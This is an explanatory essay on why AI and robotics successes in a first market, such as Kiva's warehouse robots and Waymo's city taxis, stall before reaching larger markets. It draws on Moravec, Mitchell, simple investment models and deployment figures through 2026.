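# Premature saturation in AI: why early demonstrations fail to reach larger markets

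## What premature saturation means and why one market is expected to lead to the next

Driverless robots are common in warehouses, but most families still drive their own cars. According to The Robot Report (2026), Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of automated warehouse vehicles, for $775 million in 2012 and put its one-millionth robot to work in 2025. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists several published forecasts for self-driving cars, including one that ten million would be on the road by 2020, and none came true. Driverless cars do carry passengers in some cities, but as taxis owned by companies that decide where they can go. Waymo, for example, began taking selected riders onto San Francisco's freeways in November 2025. A family's car has to use roads that nobody can rearrange to suit it, whereas a warehouse owner can arrange the building to suit the robots.

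Premature saturation occurs when a system's capability or sales level off in the market it already serves (the first market) before it can serve the next one. The next market is the larger or harder one that its makers or investors expect it to enter. Saturation is premature only if there is such an expectation. A milking machine used only in dairies has not saturated prematurely, because nobody expected it to be used elsewhere. A claim of premature saturation also needs a date, since a stall can last twenty years and then end.

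"Premature saturation" is a descriptive label here, not an established term in the study of markets. It has a different, settled meaning in neural network research. In *Premature Saturation in Backpropagation Networks*, Vitela and Reifman use it for a training fault in which output units get stuck near 0 or 1 early on, and the training procedure then barely changes the weights that feed them.

### Three things it is not

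In AI, "saturation" usually refers to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots*, a think-tank paper, applies the word to models that surpass the benchmarks set for them. A saturated benchmark is too easy to separate good models from better ones, though the models may still be improving. A top score also doesn't show that the skill in the test's name is ready for sale. Tests with names like "reading comprehension" cover only narrow versions of the skill, as Mitchell points out, and models can score well on them through statistical shortcuts. Benchmark saturation and a stalled market can occur together or separately.

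Premature saturation is different from a technology that stops improving. A product can grow cheaper and sturdier every year in its first market and come no closer to the next, if the next market needs some other improvement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a similar case in *Robots, After All* (2003). For decades, he wrote, the computers available to robot researchers ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), far too slow for a machine that has to see. Computing was getting cheaper throughout, but the gains went into more and smaller computers instead of faster ones.

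Premature saturation leaves willing buyers unserved, whereas in a full market everyone who wants the product has it. A full market can push a technology forward. By 1990, on Moravec's account, research laboratories had as many computers as they could use, and only then did further gains go into speed. His example of premature saturation is the robots that several small American companies built in the 1980s for transport, floor cleaning and security. These often cost more than $50,000 and needed experts to install them. No company sold more than a few dozen in a decade, and all of them slowly went out of business. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 2008 for Scientific American, Moravec recalled that makers of the more advanced machines that followed found many industrial customers eager to automate such jobs, but most lost interest when they learned that every change of route required a specialist.

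### Moravec's ladder

People expect a factory machine to lead to a household one because they assume a market ladder, in which profits from each market pay for the step to the next, or success there attracts the money for it. *Mass Market Mobile Utility Robots by 2005* (Moravec, 1999) gives the clearest early version of this idea. Moravec's first product was to be a "navigation head" the size of a basketball, with a ring of stereoscopic cameras, a 1,000-MIPS computer and mapping software. Factories would fit it to the kinds of transport and cleaning machines they already used. The growing industrial market would then support the development of small home vacuum cleaners, around 2005. More capable home robots that could handle objects as well as travel would follow. Sometime after 2010, "universal robots" would be able to do many simple chores, with a separate program for each chore.

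Most of Moravec's reasons came from studying why earlier robots had failed to spread. Driverless carts had been in use since 1954, when one began pulling loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina. Most of the later ones followed wires in the concrete floor. Laying the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fixed the routes, so the carts were worth the money only in large factories where little changed. A robot that made its own map would remove that cost, but mapping takes computing power, which was too expensive for a long time. Moravec reckoned that a robot's computer could at best replace a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. In the 1990s, the ordinary computers in research robots went from 1 MIPS to 10, 100 and then 1,000. At 100 MIPS, the best experimental robots could already find their way around office corridors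 for days.

In Moravec's experience, buyers rejected robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot, but they would forgive a fault after six months without trouble. He planned to extend trouble-free operation from days to months by using three-dimensional maps, which were about a thousand times richer than flat ones. In 1992 his group cut the computation needed for such maps a hundredfold, and by 1996 it had a test program that mapped a room down to the centimetre.

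His view of the market explains why he expected each product to lead to the next. He thought hundreds of thousands of industrial sites could use a robot that navigated reliably, and eventually hundreds of millions of homes could too. In 2003 he expected the hardware, which then cost several thousand dollars a unit, to reach consumer prices within five to ten years. He predicted that commercial success would bring competitors and investment, and that capability, sales, quality and cost-effectiveness would rise together in a "mutually reinforcing spiral".

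Robot vacuum cleaners did reach homes by about the date Moravec predicted, although the popular one, iRobot's Roomba, moved at random and made no map. The general home robot has not followed. Moravec's estimates also changed. In 2003 he thought that 1,000 MIPS would guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar places, and he expected universal robots by about 2020. In the 2008 article he raised the computing requirement to 10,000 MIPS but, oddly, moved the date for universal robots up to 2010. The tenfold rise is the more telling change, because it suggests he was still learning how far away the next market was while already working toward it.

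The hard part turned out to be handling objects, which is roughly where his second generation of home robots was supposed to begin. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in a 2026 review that robots that navigate are in commercial use, delivering food in several cities, moving goods in warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure. Most tasks that involve handling or assembling things remain in the laboratory. Epoch AI also warns against reading too much into a demonstration, which shows that a system can do a task under conditions its makers chose, because the system may still fail at that task in ordinary use.

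The idea that one market leads to the next still has appeal. Colossus, a publication for investors, describes robotics as progressing from factory lines to warehouses and then to "open worlds" full of unfamiliar objects and people, with better software opening each new market. This description is good evidence that some investors expect such a progression, but not that it will happen.

### Who pays for the next market

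In 1999, Moravec wrote of an industrial business that would support the development of home products. By 2003, he was also counting on investment that success would attract. These two sources of money behave differently in a simple model.

Suppose that entering the next market costs *F* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that success is worth *V*. Investors who care only about the average outcome will pay if *pV* exceeds *F*. Otherwise the firm must pay for entry from its first market's profits, which takes *F*/*R* years if those profits are *R* a year.

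A hypothetical firm makes $50 million a year in profit from its first market. Entering the next market costs $2 billion, and success there is worth $20 billion. Profits alone would take 40 years to cover the cost, so in practice the firm needs investors. If they put the chance of success at 20%, the prospect is worth $4 billion, twice its cost, and they invest. If they lower their estimate to 8%, it is worth $1.6 billion, less than its cost, and they stop. The break-even probability is the entry cost divided by the value of success, *F*/*V*, which here is 10%. The investors' decision changes only because their estimate does, since the technology and the profits from the first market are the same in both cases.

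The model leaves out how long success takes, and a long wait can deter investors just as doubt can. If the $20 billion arrives ten years from now and investors discount future money at 10% a year, it is worth about $7.7 billion today. A 20% chance of it is worth about $1.5 billion, which is less than the cost of entry. A firm can therefore lose its backers because success is further off, even if they are as sure as before that it will come.

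Estimates also tend to fall together, so in the model's terms a failure in one market can lower *p* for firms in quite different ones. Mitchell quotes a 1984 warning by the AI researcher Drew McDermott that autonomous vehicles might fail to arrive, every start-up might fail, and the backlash might be so strong that nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. About five years later a general "AI winter", a long spell of low funding and low confidence, set in. Machine translation had already been through its own collapse in the 1960s.

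But investors will sometimes fund a technology before any product has found its buyers. State of AI had predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as the makers struggled to find a market, but funding roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. Its post-mortem, *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, argues that investors were buying an option on a much larger business, in which AI models would turn robots into a general platform.

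The invented firm shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose its chance of success is still 8%, but a $200 million trial would reveal whether the true chance is 40% or zero, with a one-in-five probability that it is 40% (a fifth of 40% is 8%). Investing the full $2 billion without the trial loses $400 million on average. If the investors instead pay for the trial first and continue only if the chance is 40%, then one time in five they spend $2 billion on a prospect worth $8 billion. After the cost of the trial, they gain $1 billion on average. Small early investments can therefore make sense in a market that does not justify the large one, so heavy early investment is weak evidence that the larger market is close.

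### The first-step fallacy

The trial is worth running only if it separates the good case from the bad, and many first successes do not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, used "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating a first success as a point on a continuous path to the goal, so that every improvement, however small, counts as progress. Mitchell lists this first among four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts in AI, and repeats a comparison from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened the mistake to claiming that a monkey that climbs a tree has made progress towards reaching the moon.

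Bar-Hillel argued that getting a machine to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing the thing well. Dreyfus also doubted the direction, because more steps of the same kind might never reach the goal, just as climbing ever taller trees never gets anyone to the moon. If a firm has only underestimated the distance, *F* goes up and *V* arrives later, but a patient investor may still succeed. If the direction is wrong, *p* is close to zero and more money will not raise it.

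A successful demonstration can be weak evidence that the next market is within reach. The invented firm again starts with an 8% chance that it is. The firm's demonstration is certain to succeed if the market is within reach, but it would also succeed nine times in ten if the market were out of reach, because the makers picked the route, the lighting and the objects. A success therefore raises the estimate only from 8% to just under 9%, still short of the 10% break-even. If the demonstration were harder, so that it would succeed only three times in ten with the market out of reach, a success would raise the estimate to about 22%, and investors should pay. The first-step fallacy amounts to treating success in the easy demonstration as if it were success in the hard one.

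Mitchell was writing about general intelligence, which nobody can specify well. Her argument is somewhat weaker for markets, because people can specify the price and reliability a market requires in advance. Moravec had specified both. He knew that one month without faults was too little and six months was about enough, so he is very unlikely to have mistaken a robot in a corridor for a finished product. He was more at risk of misjudging the later steps, for which he had no comparable test.

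However, first successes do sometimes carry over quickly. A forum post titled *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* accepts that the fallacy is real but points out that DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, to MuZero, which learned several games without being given the rules. Richard Ngo (2021), in a forum thread on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objected that it "seems misguided" to deny that the language model GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. The later history of language models supports Ngo more than the sceptics on that example. He also granted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as a computer game, and tasks with little. The DeepMind and GPT-3 successes were both in software, where developers can try again at little expense and without breaking anything.

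For a firm that sells machines, the benefits of a first success are easy to place in the model. Revenue raises *R* and shortens the wait. Engineers can use data from machines in use to find faults they would never have seen in a laboratory, and staff who have shipped one product make fewer mistakes on the second. Either benefit can lower *F* or raise the true *p*. Confidence raises only the investors' estimate of *p*, but that may be enough to secure funding, which may then pay for the improvements that make the estimate accurate.

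How much of the data and skill passes to the next market depends on whether the two markets produce the same failures. Moravec supplied some of the best evidence against his own ladder. Some robots had worked faultlessly for years, he wrote in 2008, because their makers fixed the most frequent failures, then the rarer ones that these had hidden. Engineers call these rarer cases the long tail, meaning the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a system is reliable. This method had worked only on prearranged routes. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could still confuse the robots, and years of repairs on one route had done little to prepare them for a building that nobody had arranged for them.

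## Mobile robots in warehouses

Kiva Systems prepared the warehouse for its robots, whereas Moravec wanted robots that could cope with a building nobody had prepared. Mick Mountz founded Kiva in January 2003 after working at Webvan, an online grocer that spent several hundred million dollars on a few highly automated warehouses and still could not fill orders cheaply enough to make money. In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008) explained the problem he wanted to solve by following an order for two books through a large warehouse. Two pickers in different zones each fetched one of the books, along with books for many other customers. A third worker separated them onto a sorting machine, and a fourth put the order back together and packed it. Kiva's robots would instead bring the shelves to one worker, who stayed in one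 place.

### How the Kiva system worked

Kiva stored goods on pods, which were shelving units three feet square. The pods stood on a grid in the middle of the floor, with workstations around the edge. The robots, called drive units, fit under the pods and lifted them off the ground.

When an order arrived, a central program assigned it to a station, preferring one that already had similar orders so that a single pod might serve several of them. The program then chose a pod and a drive unit, weighing the distance against the number of wanted products on the pod. The drive unit's own software planned a route across the grid with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The drive unit collected the pod, joined the queue at the station and turned the pod so that the right side faced the worker. Laser pointers and lights showed the worker which item to take and which box to put it in. The drive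 unit then parked the pod in any free space, with fast-selling goods near the stations and slow-selling ones at the back.

A few pods were always waiting, so a worker got a new one every six seconds. In a three-month trial at a candy warehouse in 2005, a picker who had previously driven a forklift filled five to six times as many orders as before. The office supplier Staples began with 30 robots at a Pennsylvania warehouse in 2006 and soon had more than 150. Its workers there filled orders at over twice the old rate. These are the company's own figures, and Staples's continued purchases are better evidence that the robots were useful.

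The robots also have to know where they are. According to the technology site BTW Media, Amazon's robots now do this by reading coded markers on the floor, and Amazon tightly controls who may enter the area where they run.

Most of the problems that had defeated earlier mobile robots don't arise on such a floor. A robot there reads its position off the ground, so it doesn't need Moravec's three-dimensional maps. It doesn't have to predict what people will do, because they are elsewhere. It doesn't have to recognise its load or work out how to grip it, because the pods are all made to be lifted from below. A person does the remaining job of finding one bottle of shampoo among the other things in a bin and taking it out. Wurman and colleagues contrasted their "controlled, known environment" with planetary exploration and search and rescue, and credited that environment with making the system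 practical.

Unlike the older wire-guided carts, Kiva's robots did not need fixed routes. Kiva could set up a two-station system in a day and a 50-station warehouse in weeks. When an electrician at one site had to drive a lifting platform across the floor, the staff closed off the area in the software and the robots went around it.

A warehouse floor prepared for robots still needs maintenance. BTW Media describes a 2019 project by MIT and Amazon Robotics on fallen products, spills, broken-down drive units and dirty markers. To reach a stranded robot safely, employees may have to close an area much larger than the robot, which blocks busy lanes and leaves pickers waiting. The layout therefore turns some hard engineering problems into routine work for people, and that work should be counted in the unit cost, which is the full cost of one pick.

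### A million robots

Kiva's customers could usually expect to recover their investment in one to three years, but Kiva itself was not yet profitable when Amazon bought it. Between the completion of the sale in May 2012 and the end of that year, it brought in $61 million and made an operating loss of $62 million.

The robot fleet grew quickly under Amazon. *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce* (Thubron) gives a figure of 350,000 robots in 2021, which implies that Amazon added more than 160,000 a year on average until it reached a million. Amazon announced the millionth robot, at a site in Japan, on 30 June 2025 and said its robots worked in more than 300 facilities.

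Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (October 2026) still puts Amazon's total only at "more than a million". Most of the robots are small platforms that carry whole shelves, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026), so they do essentially the same job as Kiva's robots did in 2006. Robotic arms are a smaller group, though an Amazon finance executive expected their number to more than double during 2026.

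Robots help with about three in four of Amazon's deliveries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the work is automated, because it counts an order even if the robot only brought the shelf and a person did the rest. The person's job has also changed. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, which drew partly on records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more minor ones, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the additional minor injuries. The comparison can't show that the robots caused either difference, but it is consistent with a layout in which workers no longer walk between shelves and instead repeat the same reach all day.

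### Picking varied objects

The obvious next step was to replace the person at the station. From 2015 Amazon held a yearly contest, the Amazon Picking Challenge, on a simplified version of the job. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) describes its two tasks. In picking, a robot moved items from a rack into a tote, an open box. In stowing, which the organisers added in 2016, it moved items from the tote to the rack.

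*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. A person could do a harder version of the task at about 400 items an hour with hardly any mistakes. The 2016 winning team, from Delft, reached about 100 an hour. Its members thought they could make the robot perhaps 50% faster, and their high stowing scores convinced them that existing technology could handle medium-sized products in a box. But *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) calls picking from cluttered shelves an open problem.

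The robotic arms Amazon uses have done best where the objects are most alike. Robin, which Amazon first tested in 2021, lifts sealed parcels from a pile with suction cups. Packaging gives each parcel a label and a fairly regular shape, which removes most of the variety the arm would otherwise have to handle. In a production study summarised by BTW Media, Robin succeeded in 98% of more than 200 million attempts, and by 2024 it was working in dozens of warehouses.

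Sparrow, which handles loose products, is harder to judge. Amazon has said the robot can handle more than 200 million different products, but has not said how often it completes a move or how often a person has to step in. Sparrow moves goods between containers, which is easier than reaching into a crowded shelf.

To save floor space, Amazon packs goods tightly into pods, which are shelves with fabric-covered compartments. A person can feel their way past the fabric, but a robot arm that can't sense contact either stops when it touches the fabric or smashes through it (Fortune, 2025). The pods made it easy to automate moving the shelves, because a drive unit only has to lift them, but they made it harder to automate handling the items inside.

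Vulcan, a warehouse robot that Amazon unveiled in May 2025, has force sensors. One version stows items in bins, using an arm to pull aside the elastic bands that hold the contents in and a blade to push the contents over and make room. *Stow* (2025), a paper on the system, reports that the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour during March 2025, against 243 for people on the same floor. That is 92% of human speed, compared with about 8% for the best robots in 2015 and 25% in 2016. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but speed is no longer the main obstacle to stowing.

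Reliability and coverage are bigger obstacles. The stowing robots succeeded in a little over 85% of the 100,000 attempts studied. After some failures the robot still held the item and could try again, but after others a person had to pick up a dropped product or deal with a crushed box.

In a trial of the picking version, the robot's success rate was much higher when measured against attempts than against requests. The trial ran for about six hours each weekday in one warehouse. From January to March 2025, the warehouse's software assigned the robot 6,561 requests. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of the attempts but only 71% of the requests. People had to pick the remaining 29%. An engineer who wants to improve the gripper needs the success rate per attempt, but the warehouse manager needs the rate per request because it determines how many human stations the building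 has to keep.

A robot like this can still be useful as a helper. *Stow* estimates that if robots filled only the top rows of the pods, people would work 4.5% faster overall and would no longer need stepladders. That gain would be far smaller than the one from Kiva, which at least doubled each worker's output.

Vulcan has spread slowly. Hogg (2025) reported in May 2025 that it was working in Spokane, Washington, and on trial in Hamburg, with more sites to follow in 2026. In October 2026, Infobae named the same two cities and said the wider expansion would come in 2027.

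Amazon announced Blue Jay in October 2025 and had stopped using it by 25 February 2026, when it added a note saying so to the announcement. The system was a set of coordinated arms that combined three workstations into one. Amazon had developed it in just over a year, while earlier systems had taken three or more. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), the original announcement, said that Blue Jay could already handle about 75% of the types of item that Amazon stores.

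Blue Jay was expensive, difficult to make and a poor fit for the flow of work, according to BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation*. It also hung from the ceiling in a type of warehouse whose automation was part of the structure, which left little room for later changes. Its planned successor would stand on the floor, in warehouses that Amazon can assemble from smaller modules, according to Fox News' *Amazon shelves Blue Jay warehouse robot*. Amazon replied, in TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, that Blue Jay had been a prototype and that other projects would reuse its technology. That may well be true, but the original announcement did not make it clear. The reported reasons for dropping Blue Jay have little to do with what its arms could pick up. It handled three-quarters of the item types but lasted only about four months after its launch, so a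 high coverage figure does not show that a system will stay in use.

### The order volume that repays a robotic site

Amazon is an unusual customer for robots because it also designs them, can alter its buildings to suit them and keeps whatever they save. Other firms have less freedom. In *Usability Squared*, Sankaran and Knepper (2019) doubted that an outsider could build even a serviceable warehouse system of this kind without expert help at every level, although the separate pieces were attainable. A retailer can buy a finished system instead, but it needs enough orders to pay for it.

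The saving on each order from warehouse robots can be small. In an example from Wurman and colleagues, a bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day replaces 75 workers on each shift with 25 workers and about 200 robots. At $10 an hour, over two eight-hour shifts and 250 days, it saves $2 million a year, or 8 cents a box. Kiva's customers usually expected a system to pay for itself in one to three years, so the bookseller could spend between $2 million and $6 million. With a tenth of the orders, it would save about a tenth as much, and a system at the same price would take at least ten years to pay for itself.

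Grocery margins are low, so retailers have little room for error. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses, which used technology from the British company Ocado. At the same time it expanded its work with Instacart and DoorDash, whose self-employed shoppers collect orders from ordinary stores. The warehouses needed huge amounts of expensive equipment. Tom Andersson, a warehouse automation analyst, explained in The Irish Times' *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* that such a site, like a factory, makes money only above a minimum throughput. Planning can take three years, so a retailer has to guess demand long before the first order.

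A made-up site shows how this works. Suppose that it costs $60 million to build and lasts 12 years, or $5 million a year if interest is left out. Maintenance and technical staff cost another $3 million a year, however many orders come in. Each order costs $4 less to fill there than in a shop. The break-even volume is the yearly fixed cost divided by the saving per order:

$$N = \frac{\$5\text{ million} + \$3\text{ million}}{\$4} = 2\text{ million orders a year}$$

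This is about 5,500 orders a day. A retailer that expects 2.5 million orders a year would project an annual gain of $2 million from the site. If only 1.4 million orders arrive, the site loses $2.4 million a year, even if every robot works perfectly.

The retailer might still keep the site open. The $60 million is already spent, so if nobody will buy the equipment, the site is worth running as long as it saves more than the $3 million a year it costs to run. At a saving of $4 an order, that takes only 750,000 orders a year. But suppose the shops find a cheaper way to fill orders, such as using gig workers, and the saving falls to $2 an order. The 1.4 million orders now save $2.8 million, less than the running costs, so the retailer should close the site, even though the robots have not changed and it was right to keep the site open the year before.

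Kroger has not published the figures that would show whether this is what happened, but the example suggests that closing a finished site is stronger evidence of weak economics than declining to build one, because the builder has already paid the largest cost. A closure is poor evidence about the technology, since similar warehouses seem to do better in Britain, where customers live closer together. Picnic, an online grocer in the Netherlands, has also made progress with the same approach.

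Kiva's design reduced this risk because customers could start small. Staples bought 30 robots, saw that they worked and then bought more. Buyers of conventional systems must install enough capacity at the outset for several years of expected growth. A retailer that can add equipment in stages loses less if its forecast is wrong, and this may have helped mobile robots spread as much as any of the robots' capabilities.

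### What carried over to road vehicles

Warehouse robots and driverless cars developed in parallel, and neither descended from the other. Kiva ran its first trials in 2005, when university teams were already entering driverless cars in desert races organised by DARPA, the American military research agency. The cars came mainly from research on vehicles that could cross unprepared ground. Kiva grew out of warehouse management and research on how large numbers of software agents can share a job. Both fields used common tools, such as cheaper computers and sensors and textbook methods for planning a route.

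The methods that made Kiva reliable were also the least useful on roads, where a carmaker can't keep people out or standardise what its vehicles meet. People also help the machines differently. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the warehouse robots of his company, Robust AI, have no remote operators. If one goes the wrong way, a worker grabs it and turns it round. Waymo's taxis rely on several groups of people, including staff who can send a car instructions from elsewhere. Brooks has a company to promote, but the difference is real, because a warehouse robot usually has a trained worker within reach and a taxi in trouble has strangers around it.

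The success of Kiva's robots was very weak evidence that driverless cars were close, because the robots would have worked on their marked floors whether or not anyone could solve city traffic. The slow progress of robotic picking is equally weak evidence against driverless cars, since picking requires handling objects correctly, while driving mostly requires avoiding them.

The next markets for warehouse robots, rather than road vehicles, were picking items and serving warehouses with less volume than Amazon's. Progress in both has been much slower than in moving shelves.

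Amazon's closest equivalent to a driverless car is Proteus, a robot that moves carts through areas where people walk. It first appeared in Nashville in 2022 and worked only around the loading docks. In June 2026 Amazon presented a version that it intends to use throughout its buildings. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* described this version as still in laboratory tests, with a European launch due in the first half of 2027. Proteus still has an easier job than a driverless car, because it can usually stop when it cannot determine what to do.

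## Driverless taxis in selected cities

A driverless car in traffic can't always stop when its software is unsure, because a car stopped in a live lane is also a hazard. The driverless taxis now in service descend from vehicles that competed in three DARPA races. In the first, in March 2004, the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles of a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won. Two years later six finished the Urban Challenge, a course of roughly 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic laws among other moving cars but met no pedestrians.

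Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009, which became Waymo in 2016. Andrej Karpathy, who later led computer vision for Tesla's driver-assistance software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a ride he took in one of the project's cars in about 2014 was close to perfect. Yet Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only in suburbs of Phoenix.

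In 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced plans for up to 20,000 electric cars, which they said could serve a million trips a day. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In 2026 Waymo provided half a million trips a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is about 7% of the daily number in the Jaguar plan.

Two well-funded developers of driverless cars, Argo AI and Cruise, closed. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, shut down in October 2022. Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and the company shifted its effort to driver assistance. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of them. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull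 over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the incident. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money that growth would still take. The owners of both companies attributed their decisions to delay and cost rather than to a belief that driverless taxis were impossible.

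### What the levels of automation measure

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but a person must supervise it at all times. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks it is designed or approved for. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, and no company sells one.

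The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives or how much ground it covers. A shuttle that circles one car park with nobody in charge is at Level 4, while a car that can handle most of a country's roads while its owner supervises is at Level 2. A company can therefore reach Level 4 early by choosing an easy domain. Waymo's taxis use remote assistance, meaning advice from a person elsewhere when the car cannot proceed alone, but they are still at Level 4 because the car does the driving.

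### The long tail and the march of nines

Suppose a car fails once per 1,000 miles on average. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration about 98% of the time (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98). A car a thousand times more reliable would complete it almost every time, so a passenger on a single ride could hardly tell the two apart. The difference shows quickly in a large fleet. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Over that distance, cars that fail once per 1,000 miles would fail about 33,300 times, or about 360 times a day.

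The long tail makes such a car slow to improve. Imagine 1,000 different odd situations, each of which arises once per million miles and defeats the car. Together they cause one failure every 1,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers can fix a situation for good once a test car has met it. After *m* million test miles, the share of situations that no car has yet met is about

$$e^{-m}$$

After 2.3 million miles, the car's failure rate falls to a tenth, from once per 1,000 miles to once per 10,000. Another 2.3 million miles cuts it to a tenth again. Karpathy calls this the "march of nines". He says going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and reaching 99.9% takes the same again. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

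Rare situations on real roads are probably harder to cover. If the situations that remain arise only once per 10 million miles, the next nine takes 23 million test miles instead of 2.3 million. Developers can reduce this mileage by simulating rare events, but they can only simulate events they have thought of.

The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. By Hubbard's figures, a Waymo car in California stopped for remote help about once every 206 miles, so roughly 91% of 20-mile drives would need no help, which is one nine. The cars touched something, however lightly, only about once every 166,000 miles, so more than 99.98% of 20-mile drives would involve no contact, which is nearly four nines.

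### Waymo's growth and its rivals

Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. By then it served ten American cities with about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. This tenfold growth in 22 months means that weekly rides doubled every six or seven months on average.

Waymo's growth seems to have slowed since. At the earlier pace, it would have reached a million rides a week by about October. Late that month it was still reporting "more than 500,000", now across 15 metropolitan areas, and aiming for a million by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) gave the same figure on 3 December. The figure is a minimum, so the true number may be well above it.

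The California data are more exact. Waymo completed 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter, 3% fewer than in the second. Ridership was weak in July and August but reached a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

Waymo's service has spread to new cities faster than it has grown in California. It covered six metropolitan areas in February 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities on 2 September, when Waymo began opening rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. But in February the company had hoped to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. Waymo is also still small compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Uber provides more than a million trips an hour, according to Liberal.gr, so it matches Waymo's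 weekly total in about half an hour.

Waymo has had plenty of money for this expansion. It raised $16 billion in February and borrowed for the first time in October, taking a $5 billion loan (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Tesla is well behind Waymo on unsupervised driving. Its taxis rely on cameras, whereas Waymo's also use radar, laser scanners and detailed maps. Tesla's cheaper equipment could make expansion easier if the equipment is reliable enough. Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. A year later the company announced unsupervised rides throughout the Austin area. According to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026), it had about 50 vehicles there, compared with Waymo's 250 or more, and customers sometimes waited over half an hour. Outsiders were slow to accept the announcement. In mid-2026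 Brooks wrote that Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis all had a person on board or in a car following behind. In August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) still treated the claim as uncertain.

By 3 September Tesla claimed a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. That is less than 1% of Waymo's total, but it grew quickly once Tesla removed most of its in-car monitors. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* lists services in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, as well as the San Francisco Bay Area, where a monitor still rides along. Tesla has also begun public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

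Waymo is not the only company to have taken driverless taxis well beyond a trial. In China, Pony.ai and WeRide run paid services, and Baidu said in autumn 2025 that its cars were giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. In the United States, Amazon's Zoox had small service areas in two cities in 2025. Brooks judged in mid-2026 that Zoox's San Francisco service had grown but was still not really open to the public.

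### Why Waymo left the freeways twice

In May 2026, six months after it began offering freeway rides, Waymo paused them because its cars had driven into construction zones closed to traffic. Miller (2026) reports more than a dozen such incidents in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. Waymo changed its software and gradually restored the rides from late July. Its weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August, before reaching a record in September. Hubbard links the dip to the freeway pause, and the timing fits, although the data cannot show how many customers left for that reason.

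The cars made the same mistake again. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers in a traffic break switch on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, for example while a crew clears debris. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the swerving police car with its lights on made it clear that he should not pass.

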